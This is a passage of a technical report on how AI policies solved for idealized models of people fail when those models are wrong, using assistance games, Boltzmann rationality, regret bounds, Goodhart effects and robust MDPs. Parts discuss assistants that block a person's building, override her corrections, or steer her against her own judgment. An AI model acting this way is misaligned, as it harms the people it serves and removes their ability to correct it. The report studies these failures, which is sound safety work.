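# How policies solved for an idealized model of people behave when the model is wrong

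## Policies, modelled games and kinds of failure

An AI system that works with people follows a *policy*, a rule that picks an action based on what the system has observed so far. Engineers compute or train the policy for a *modelled game*, which is a formal description of the environment, the people in it, and the reward (a number that measures how well things go). Many models of people rest on an idealized normative assumption, that people choose as a theory of rational choice prescribes, for example by always picking what is best for them. Actual people forget, misjudge and change their minds. A *misspecification* is any difference between the modelled game and the situation in which the policy runs.

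A policy that is optimal for the people in the model can fail with real people in several ways. It may help less than its designers expected, do damage by accident, or, because it optimizes well, work against the person it should serve. Distinguishing these failures takes some vocabulary from decision theory and machine learning. We can explain most of it with one example, an assistant that helps someone build a house but cannot see the plan.

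### A house with a hidden plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant like the one in this example in the video game Minecraft. A woman has a house in mind and builds it block by block. The assistant can also lay and break blocks. The *state* is the current arrangement of blocks and the positions of the two builders. Each action that brings the building closer to her plan earns a reward of +1, and each wrong block earns a reward of −1.

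If the assistant could see the plan and worked alone, it would face a *Markov decision process*. This consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the blocks got where they are. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

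When the assistant can't see the woman's plan, the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The assistant must act on a *belief*, which is a probability for each plan she might have. After each block she lays, the assistant updates this belief by Bayes' rule, raising the probability of plans that made the block likely and lowering the rest. How likely a block is under a given plan depends on how a woman with that plan would build, so the assistant needs a model of her before it can learn anything from watching her.

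### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this situation into a game for two players. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward from someone's behaviour.) Fern and colleagues had studied a close relative in 2014, but they treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a decision-maker, because only a decision-maker can have a reason to teach. Researchers now mostly call the result an *assistance game*. Formally it is a tuple

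$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $S$, the set of states (arrangements of blocks);
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the assistant, or "robot";
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state given the present one and both actions;
- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters $\theta$ (every house she might want), and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward;
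- $P_0$, the probability distribution over starting states and values of $\theta$;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and $\theta$ from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both see the state, both act, and both receive the same reward. In some later versions the human moves first and the assistant responds. A human policy $\pi_H$ and an assistant policy $\pi_R$ together produce a shared return, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

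$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The assistant's return depends on the person's reward, so learning about that reward helps it get a higher return. This gives the assistant an incentive to find out about the plan without being programmed to do so, and gives the person an incentive to teach it.

The return $J$ depends on both the human policy $\pi_H$ and the assistant policy, so an assistant policy is good or bad only relative to a human policy. The *best response* to a fixed $\pi_H$ is the assistant policy that maximizes $J$. Finding it means solving an ordinary POMDP, which computers can do at least approximately, but someone has to supply $\pi_H$ first.

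Solving for both policies at once doesn't avoid this problem, because the best pair includes a human policy, which is itself a model of the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair also reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker and $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. But the human policy in that pair describes how she would act if she and the assistant had coordinated perfectly before she learned $\theta$. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a form this coordination might take, in which the user transmits the reward parameters to the agent and both then run a normal learning algorithm with the reward known to both. In the house example, the woman's opening blocks could spell out a catalogue number. No one builds that way without first agreeing on the catalogue, and an assistant that reads ordinary opening blocks as a number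 will start building the wrong house.

### What the model assumes about the person

The human in a modelled game usually knows what she wants, picks the best option, sees everything relevant, and expects the assistant to interpret her. Researchers tend to adopt these idealizations together, but they can drop one and keep the others.

In the standard game, the human knows her preference $\theta$ from the start and it never changes, whereas a real person building a house may discover partway through that she dislikes the porch. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference vary from round to round, and even lets an adversary choose it based on earlier rounds. The human still knows her current preference in each round.

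Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the assumption that the human sees the whole situation to cut the complexity of solving the game by an exponential factor. Their method also works for humans who are less than rational, so it relaxes the assumption of rationality but relies more heavily on that of full sight. Their model therefore doesn't cover a woman who cannot see the back wall, however well she chooses.

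The expectation of being interpreted is the least familiar of the four. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which a woman makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52 and she works as if alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began with all values of $\theta$ equally likely, and that assumes she is an expert working alone, learns only that $\theta$ is above one half. It makes 90 paperclips, and the total value is about 47.8. If she instead makes one of each to communicate her preferences, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51.

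Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person *literal* if they simply pursue the objective and *pedagogic* if they choose actions to teach a robot the objective. A robot can mistake either kind of person for the other. They warn that designers who infer objectives from behaviour, instead of specifying them by hand, may only replace that problem with the equally hard one of specifying a model of the human.

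All of this is *normative* modelling, which specifies how a person with given goals ought to choose, whereas *descriptive* modelling represents how people do choose, sensibly or not. Normative modelling has the practical advantage of needing no data. Given $\theta$, the designer computes the best action and assumes that the woman takes it. A descriptive model needs recordings of people at work and has the same gaps as the recordings.

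The commonest compromise is the *Boltzmann-rational* human, who chooses better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

$$P(a \mid s; \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including everything that follows, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours high values. She picks at random when $\beta = 0$, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ she always picks a best option, choosing with equal probability among ties. Some authors write the same formula with a "temperature", $1/\beta$.

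Suppose the woman can put her next block on the north side, where her plan has a wall (value +1), or on the south side, where it has none (value −1). With $\beta = 1$ the two weights are $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so she picks the north side with probability 2.72/3.09, or 88%. This probability is 73% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.8% with $\beta = 3$. It depends only on $\beta$ times the difference between the two values.

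The assistant uses the formula in reverse, to infer the person's goal from their actions. If it initially considers a north wall and a south wall equally likely, one block on the north side raises its belief in the north wall to 88% under $\beta = 1$ and to 99.8% under $\beta = 3$. A designer who sets $\beta$ too high therefore builds an assistant that draws near-certain conclusions from single actions, even when they are mistakes.

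The formula is still normative. It takes the correct ranking of options from rational choice theory and adds noise, so that the best option is always the most likely and worse mistakes are rarer. No positive $\beta$ fits a woman who miscounts the same way every time and so builds each wall one block too high. Adding noise does not by itself make other models realistic either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a boundedly rational human whose judgments contain random error, but it assumes that both players know the size of that error and the distribution from which her tastes are drawn, which an assistant in real use is not guaranteed to know.

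Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared them with simulated builders. After five minutes, the people had completed 42% of the house. Two normative models, trained purely to maximize reward, had completed 96% and 97%, one of them using a learning method that approximates Boltzmann choice. Models trained purely to imitate the recordings predicted individual actions far better, but they had completed only 13 to 18% at the same point, probably because small errors accumulated. Models that combined imitation with planning came within two percentage points of the human figure. Five people is a small sample, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of more than fifty points between the people and the reward maximizers. The imitators' slowness suggests that descriptive models also fail, in different ways.

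### Three yardsticks

A policy fails only relative to some standard. Three natural standards are the value that the model predicted, the value of the best response to the real person, and the *no-assistance baseline*, which is what the person achieves without the policy. The same behaviour can be a failure by one standard but not by another.

In an invented example, the woman lays one block, on the north or the south side. The assistant can then follow her by laying a whole row next to it, or wait. A row on the correct side is worth 10 to her. A row on the wrong side is worth −30, because she has to break it out again. If $p$ is the probability that her block is in the right place, following her is worth $10p - 30(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when $p$ exceeds three quarters. Waiting is worth 0, the same as having no assistant. The value of her own block is the same either way, so it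 is left out. The designer assumes $\beta = 3$, and the policy solved for under that assumption is to follow her. The assistant then uses this policy with three different women.

| The real woman | Her block is right | Value the model predicted | Value achieved | Best response to her | No assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 3$ | 99.8% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 (follow) | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 88% | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 (follow) | 0 |
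| $\beta = 0.5$ | 73% | 9.9 | −0.8 | 0 (wait) | 0 |

With the woman at $\beta = 1$, the policy earns about half the reward predicted under its model, but no other policy would have served her better. Its *regret*, the reward lost compared with a stated better policy, is therefore zero when measured against the best response to her, and the shortfall is entirely an error in the prediction. With the woman at $\beta = 0.5$, the regret is only 0.8, but this failure is more important because she would have done better without the assistant.

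Regret means little unless the comparison is specified. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* defines an "assistance regret" that measures the joint success of human and assistant over many rounds, so a poor score may be partly due to the human. The best response to a real person is the hardest comparison to obtain because nobody has a real person's policy written down, so experimenters have to use a substitute, such as a skilled human helper. The no-assistance baseline is easier to measure. In the Minecraft simulations, the modelled human needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with the trained assistant.

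### Kinds of failure

The no-assistance baseline is the main criterion for sorting failures. The working definitions below are meant for grading evidence, and other writers set the boundaries between categories differently.

A *benign failure* is one in which the policy helps less than its model predicted but leaves people no worse off than the no-assistance baseline, and they can still correct it. For example, the woman at $\beta = 1$ gains 5.2 instead of the predicted 9.9, and she can break out a row she does not want. The label applies to averages, so her case counts as benign even though about one time in eight she gets a wrong row and loses 30.

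*Undirected harm* leaves people worse off than the no-assistance baseline, although optimizing the policy did not select for the model's errors. This happens to the woman at $\beta = 0.5$. The assistant gives her blocks more weight than they deserve, and the resulting mistakes happen to outweigh the help, though nothing in its calculation favours wrong rows.

In an *adversarial failure*, the wrong model makes the policy's own optimization steer towards outcomes that are bad for people, or override their corrections. The reward can be the part of the model that is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues tried training assistants on the reward from the assistant's own blocks but not the woman's. They warn in a footnote that such an assistant may have an incentive to stop her from building so that it can lay the blocks itself. They did not observe this, and the assistants they trained in this way were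 barely helpful. The example suggests a rough test for separating adversarial failure from undirected harm, which is whether a stronger optimizer with the same wrong model would do more damage. If an assistant gains reward by blocking her, a stronger optimizer would find better ways to block her. The assistant that lays wrong rows already follows the optimal policy for its model, so more computing power would change nothing.

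Overridden correction can occur in a very small game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot who build one of two shapes together. With two blocks in place, shape A needs two more at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Under that assumption a block at the side is certain if she wants A and has a probability of one half if she wants B, because someone building B could start with either block. If the robot's initial belief in A is $b$, then after seeing a block at the side its belief is

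$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

For any $b$ below one third, this stays under one half. Suppose the person wants A and the robot starts at $b = 0.25$. If she puts a block at the side, the belief rises only to 0.4, and the robot completes B by putting the last block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain of B and completes it by putting the last block at the side. She has no move that prevents the wrong shape. Assuming she is more rational does not help, because the formula already describes the limit of perfect rationality.

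This report classes this case as adversarial because she can no longer correct the robot's mistake, which sets it apart from a mistake she could stop. It could also be classed as undirected harm, since the robot gains nothing from thwarting her. The same concern about losing control motivates the off-switch game, a small model of whether a robot will let a person turn it off.

In *exploitation by an opponent*, someone else finds and uses the situations in which the policy plays badly. Suppose a neighbour notices that the assistant lays a row of ten beside any single new block. She places one block on her own side of the boundary, and the assistant builds her a wall. The policy may serve its owner well on every ordinary day, so tests with cooperative people would not reveal the weakness. The essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues more generally that when much more powerful optimizers are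 around, making a system useful is not enough, and its builders must spend a lot of extra time securing it so that others cannot use it for their own goals.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the word "benign" differently. He calls a system benign if it optimizes in accordance with our preferences and malign if it actively optimizes for something bad. A benign system might still cause a catastrophe through incompetence. By that usage, the assistant that leaves the woman 0.8 worse off on average is benign, whereas by the definitions above it does undirected harm. Christiano has also argued that a mistaken assistant may be close to a hostile one in games of this type, because the assistant and the person can end up as adversaries if it infers her values slightly differently from how she would state them on reflection.

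## Theorems on what a policy loses when its model is wrong

Several theorems give an upper bound on a policy's regret, measured against the best policy for the real situation, when an engineer knows roughly how large the model's errors are but not where they are. Most of these theorems come from research on learning with limited data, where the wrong model is an estimate of a physical environment. They also apply to models of people, because a human with a fixed policy is part of the assistant's environment, and a mistake about her is a mistake in the transition probabilities.

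### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) reviews the standard proof and then improves on it. Assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model has the rewards right. The most any policy can earn is a reward of 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

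The lemma measures errors in the transition probabilities by *L1 distance*, which for a given state and action is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the real and modelled probabilities. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such sum for any state and action in the game. A model that moves 0.5% of the probability from one next state to another has an error of 0.01, because the sum counts the shift at both states. The proof has four steps.

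1. Take a single policy and compare its value in the model with its value in reality. At any one step, the model sends at most $\epsilon/2$ of the probability to the wrong next state.
2. The worst such mistake swaps a state worth nothing for a state worth the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The next state lies one step in the future, so its value counts $\gamma$ times. One step therefore adds at most $\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$ to the error.
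3. The same mistake can recur at every later step, with a further discount each time. Adding up all the steps multiplies the error by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives $\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$.
4. This is the most by which the model can misjudge one policy. A choice between two policies can suffer twice, because the model may underrate the policy that is really best, $\pi^*$, and overrate the policy that it ranks first, $\hat\pi$. The loss is at most the sum of the two errors:

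$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy that is optimal in the model loses at most 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is a useful guarantee. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 with the same $\epsilon$ raises the bound to 99 out of 100, which rules out almost nothing. The bound grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

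Errors in models of people are usually much larger than 0.01. Suppose a designer assumes that a woman always lays the right block, but she lays a wrong one 10% of the time. The L1 distance between the modelled and the real human policy is then 0.2, and the error in the transition probabilities can be just as large. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the formula gives an upper bound of 18 on the loss, which is more than the largest possible loss of 10.

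### How much of the ceiling is slack

Part of the trouble lies in the third step of the proof. It allows the model to misplace a fresh $\epsilon/2$ of the probability at every step, and over a long enough run this adds up to more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and the modelled distribution over states. At least a fraction $1-\epsilon/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\epsilon/2)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. When the rewards are right, this limits the error in one policy's value to

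$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}$$

Doubling this for a choice between policies gives 0.86 instead of 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 66.2 instead of 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For the woman who errs 10% of the time, the doubled bound is about 9.5 out of a possible 10. Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of two-state games whose values differ by exactly the amount in the formula, so the bound for a single policy cannot be tightened.

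The doubled figure is not merely an artefact of adding two worst cases, as an invented game with $\gamma = 0.99$ shows. At each step, an assistant can play safe for a reward of 1 or speculate for a reward of 0.51. In reality, playing safe always lets the game continue, while speculating carries a 0.5% risk of ruin, a state with a reward of 0 per step for ever. The model wrongly attaches this risk to playing safe and instead gives speculating a 0.5% chance of a jackpot, a state with a reward of 1 per step for ever and so a value of 100. Each of these errors has size 0.01. In the model, both actions let the game continue with probability 99.5%, and speculating yields $0.51 + 0.99 \times 0.005 \times 100 = 1.005$ per step against 1 for playing safe. The model's optimal policy therefore always speculates. Its real value is 34.1, against 100 for playing safe, so misplacing a probability of 0.5%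 leads to a loss of 65.9.

*Policy-aware simulator learning* is a response to this limit. Since the dependence on the horizon is tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements must come from how engineers train the model, not from sharper analysis of the gap. Other researchers get better guarantees by changing the assumptions. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) replaces L1 distance with Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the misplaced probability has moved. If a model predicts that a block will land one space to the left of where it does, the prediction is a complete miss by L1 distance but only a small error by Wasserstein distance, and the policy loses little from it when neighbouring arrangements have similar values.

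*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves regret bounds for a learner that keeps gathering data and revising its model. When the total reward of a run is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bounds grow at most logarithmically with the length of the run, and they shrink when the policies' returns vary little. The bounds require the true transition probabilities to be among the candidates the learner considers. If the designer includes only models of perfectly rational humans and the real human makes mistakes, this condition is not met and the bounds are not guaranteed to hold.

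### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

The simulation lemma also applies only when rewards are bounded above and below. Control engineers often work with costs that have no upper limit, and a tiny error in the model can then be disastrous. A *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* controller is the optimal policy for a machine whose state changes linearly, whose cost grows with the squares of the deviations and the control effort, and whose disturbances and sensor errors follow normal distributions. It combines an estimator, which estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements, with a feedback rule that acts on the estimate.

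If an optimal feedback controller can see the full state and needs no estimator, the machine stays stable even when the motor is half as strong as the model assumes, or stronger by any amount. Optimal controllers that rely on an estimator have no guaranteed margin for such errors, as the control theorist John Doyle showed with a counterexample in 1978.

His machine has two state variables, and the controller measures only one of them. Let $q$ be the weight on deviations relative to control effort in the cost, and $\sigma$ the intensity of the disturbances relative to sensor noise. The optimal gains are $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ for the feedback and $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$ for the estimator. The machine becomes unstable when the real motor is more than a fraction $1/(fd)$ stronger than the modelled one. With $q = \sigma = 60$, both gains are 10 and the margin is 1%. The margin shrinks toward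 zero as $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, so no positive margin holds for all such controllers.

Doyle's theorem is about machines and doesn't show that assistants for people are as fragile, but the two have a similar structure. The estimator uses the same model as the feedback rule to interpret measurements, much as an assistant uses its model of how a woman builds to interpret her blocks. An error in the model then affects both what the system concludes and what it does in response. One remedy is a robust policy, which is solved for the worst case in a set of models and gives up some performance under the best-guess model.

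### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

In the speculation game, the model's errors mattered because the optimization picked the action that the model overrated. Picking the best of many estimates has a milder version of this effect even if the errors are pure noise. Smith and Winkler named it the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose that several policies all have a true value of 0, and that the estimate of each contains an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The policy with the highest estimate is then the one with the luckiest error. For $n$ policies, the average size of that error is

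$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. This is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). It comes to 0.85 for three policies, about 1.5 for 10 and about 3.2 for 1,000. A designer who searches more policies will thus report a higher predicted value even though nothing has improved. Engineers who train robots in simulators run into the same inflated scores.

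Disappointment does not imply harm, however. In this example all the policies are equally good, so the choice does no harm. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that the optimizer need not be making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of their value will be too optimistic. In the terms of the previous section, the policy falls short of the value that its model predicted, but may still be the best response.

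*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options with unequal true values. If the true values are one unit apart, the person choosing picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) Even if every wrong pick were the worst option, the average true value of the picks would be 0.46 above the middle option's value, which is the average for picking at random. If the true values are three units apart, the person picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

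Smith and Winkler correct the prediction by shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. When all the options are equally uncertain and were expected to do equally well, this leaves their order unchanged, so the designer deploys the same policy but expects less from it.

### When selection does harm

Whether searching for high scores leads to bad outcomes depends on how the errors are distributed and where they occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study scores that are the sum of a true value and an error. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) They keep only the options that score above a threshold and examine how the average true value changes as the threshold rises.

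If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently light tails (extreme errors are very rare), the average true value rises without limit, provided that true values have no upper limit. If the errors are independent but heavy-tailed, so that extreme errors are fairly common compared with extreme true values, the average true value falls back to the average of all the options. A very high score then almost certainly comes from a very large error, which carries no information about true value, so the search does no better or worse than picking at random.

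Picking a policy at random can still be harmful. Most possible policies for an assistant that helps a woman build with blocks would scatter the blocks, so she would do better alone than with a randomly chosen one. Moderate selection might find a policy that helps her, but extreme selection under heavy-tailed errors would again give her one that scatters the blocks.

Options selected for high scores can have below-average true value when errors are largest where true value is low. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) work out a case in which true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and low-value options tend to have large positive errors. As the required score rises, the average true value of the options that meet it goes to zero, the lowest value possible. With scale 1 and shape 3, options that score above 20 have an average true value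 of about 1/400. True value falls faster in this example when the errors have lighter tails, so a designer cannot judge the danger from the tails alone.

An exact formula in *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows how the damage depends on the amount of search. Suppose a system draws $N$ options and takes the one with the highest score. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of options at quantile $u$ of the score distribution, so that $Q(0.99)$ belongs to options that outscore 99% of the rest. The average true value of the selected option is

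$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As $N$ grows, the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ concentrates at the top of the range, until only the true value of the highest-scoring options matters. For example, suppose true value equals the quantile for the bottom 99% of options, but the top 1% are worth −3 because they exploit a flaw in the score. On average, a random option is then worth 0.46, the highest-scoring of 4 is worth 0.64, the highest-scoring of 10 is worth 0.53, and the highest-scoring of 100 is worth −1.54. A designer who tested the system with a small search would conclude that searching helps. This meets the rough test for adversarial failure because a stronger optimizer does more damage.

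The theorems don't determine which kind of error a given model has. Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models, which stand in for human approval when language models are trained. The scores these models gave to many texts were consistent with light tails. But their reassuring theorems assume that errors are independent of true value, which they say is probably false in practice.

### Opponents and partners

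The bounds so far treat other people as part of the environment. Game theory gives a stronger guarantee for two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium policy in such a game maximizes the return $v$ that the player is guaranteed whatever the opponent does. This guarantee covers every policy the opponent could follow, so a real opponent cannot push the return below $v$, however foolishly or strangely they play.

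In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against anyone. Against someone who always plays rock, it still only breaks even, while paper would win every round. A wrong assumption about the opponent can therefore make the policy miss wins, but it can't make the policy lose on average. This guarantee holds only if the modelled game has the right rules and the solution is exact. Programs for large games like Go only approximate an equilibrium, and opponents have beaten very strong ones by finding where the approximation fails.

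Shared payoffs bring no such protection. Suppose an assistant can choose action A, which pays both players 10 if the human does her part and −100 if she does not, or action B, which always pays 5. With a perfect human, A is optimal. It is also an equilibrium, since neither player could do better by changing their own action alone. If she fails to do her part with probability $e$, the average payoff of A is

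$$10(1-e) - 100e = 10 - 110e$$

At $e = 0.1$ this is −1. The assistant would have done better with B when $e$ exceeded 5/110, or one error in 22. If having no assistant is worth 0, A does undirected harm when she errs more than one time in 11. Between those two rates, A still helps, but less than B would.

The equilibrium calculation accounts for every possible opponent in the zero-sum game, but in the shared game it accounts only for a partner who plays her half of the equilibrium. A wrong model of her is dangerous because both players lose reward if she does anything else. The assistant could choose B, the action with the best worst case, but that gives up half the available reward whenever she is reliable.

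Guarantees for assistance games therefore tend to come with conditions on the human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that over many rounds a human and an assistant can secure about 63% (exactly $1 - 1/e$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms) of what the best pair of fixed policies would earn, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks to zero. No efficient algorithm can secure a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the human has to run a learning algorithm that plans for both players and carries out her part of the plan, rather than build as she likes. Her sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins.

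### A helper whose human has the wrong model

People also depart from the ideal when they choose sensibly based on false beliefs. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) analyses a helper and a human who want the same thing but disagree about how the world works. The helper has the correct transition probabilities, $\mu_1$, while the human believes different ones, $\mu_2$. The helper commits to a policy, and the human responds with the policy that would be best if $\mu_2$ were true. The motivating example is a driver who overestimates the risk of rare accidents and takes the wheel from a self-driving car that was driving well.

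A naive helper assumes that the human shares its model. Compared with the best that the pair could achieve if both had the correct model, it loses at most

$$\frac{2\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where the numerator contains the largest L1 distance between the two models. This has the same form as the simulation lemma and the same weakness. At $\gamma = 0.95$, which the simulations in the paper use, the ceiling exceeds the largest possible return once the models differ by more than 0.025.

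A helper that knows $\mu_2$ does at least as well as the naive one, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues give a lower bound on how much it gains. The bound is higher when the human has a clear favourite among her responses, because the helper can then change its policy without changing the human's. It is also higher when the helper's actions affect the world more than she believes.

They tested the theory with simulated humans in two games where the human can override the helper but incurs a penalty each time. In one, the two share control of a car on a motorway, and the human overestimates the probability of an accident and wants to stay in a slower lane than is optimal. When the penalty was small, the naive helper did worse than letting the human's mistaken model decide everything, because she kept overriding it and the pair drove as she wished while also incurring the penalties. Measured against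 the human in sole control, this is undirected harm from a helper that knew the road perfectly and was wrong only about her. Helpers that knew her model did considerably better than either the naive helper or the human in sole control.

That success depends on the assumption that the helper is right and she is wrong. The helper anticipates how she will react to its policy and chooses one that steers her away from what she believes is best. If she were right about the ice on the road and the helper wrong, the helper would make the same calculation and steer her into danger.

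### What a worst case leaves open

An upper bound on the loss does not predict the actual loss. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the order in which a model ranks two actions, while the largest possible error can leave the value of every policy exactly right. For example, a model that gets the colour of every block wrong does no damage if colour earns no reward. The simulation lemma uses the largest error anywhere in the game, including situations that nobody reaches, but the actual error in a policy's value depends on which situations the policy visits and how much reward is at stake there.

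The best policy can depend heavily on whether people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. In the A/B game, A is a bad choice if the human slips 10% of the time whatever the stakes. But a Boltzmann-rational human with $\beta = 1$ who faces a difference of 110 between her two options would slip with a probability of about $e^{-110}$, which is never in practice, so A would be the right choice. Determining which model describes her requires observations of how people act when the stakes are high, because the payoffs alone aren't enough.

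Even a record of failures may not be enough to tell whether a wrong model or a poor decision rule caused the loss. Zhu and colleagues construct families of two-step worlds in which the same loss could be due entirely to either one, and a deployed system would produce identical records in all of them. The difference lies in actions that the system never tried, so more records of the same kind would not help.

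Their remedy is to follow a model's recommendation only when the predicted advantage is larger than a bound on the relevant error. They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on benchmarks that require calling software tools correctly. Without a learned world model (a predictor of what each action will lead to), it succeeded on 69% of tasks in one benchmark and 56% in another. When it always followed the world model, success fell to 22.5% on the first and rose to 63% on the second. With the selective rule, it succeeded on 78% and 98%, respectively.

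## Policies solved for the worst case: robust Markov decision processes

A designer who has a rough idea of how wrong a model may be can build that idea into the optimization. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the designer collects every version of the transition probabilities that seems plausible, called the *uncertainty set*, and looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst of them. Satia and Lave studied the problem in 1973, but current methods mostly build on later work. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently found efficient ways to solve the problem. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extended the approach to a larger class of uncertainty sets.

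### A guarantee with an edge

Let $R(\pi, P)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be the uncertainty set. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the robust problem as a zero-sum game. The designer commits to a policy, and an imaginary opponent called *nature* then picks, from a given set, the transition probabilities $P$ that minimize the policy's value. If the true probabilities lie in that set, the optimal policy earns at least the value of the game. An equilibrium policy has no such guarantee when payoffs are shared, but the robust problem restores one by treating the partner's behaviour as an opponent's move.

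In the A/B game, action A yields $10 - 110e$ on average when the human errs with probability $e$, and action B always yields 5. The robust choice depends on which error rates the designer allows.

| Error rates in the set | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Robust choice | Return if she never errs | Return if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | −1 | 5 | B | 5 | 5 |
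| 0 to 4% | 5.6 | 5 | A | 10 | −1 |

With the wide set, the assistant forgoes 5 whenever she is perfect. The narrow set gives it a guarantee of 5.6, but the guarantee does not hold if she errs 10% of the time, and the assistant then does the same undirected harm as one that assumed she was perfect. The policy also changes abruptly, from A at an upper limit of 4.5% to B at 4.6%.

### Solving the game one state at a time

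In a game with many states, nature has to choose transition probabilities for all of them, and the number of combinations is enormous. *Rectangularity* removes this difficulty. A set of transition probabilities is *(s,a)-rectangular* if nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. The name comes from geometry, where two numbers that vary independently, each within an interval, fill a rectangle.

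The solution then works as follows.

1. Suppose we already know $V(s')$, the best return that a policy can guarantee from each possible next state $s'$.
2. Nature's present choice does not limit its later ones, so it can hold the policy to $V(s')$ wherever the game goes next. It therefore only has to make low-value next states as likely as the set allows.
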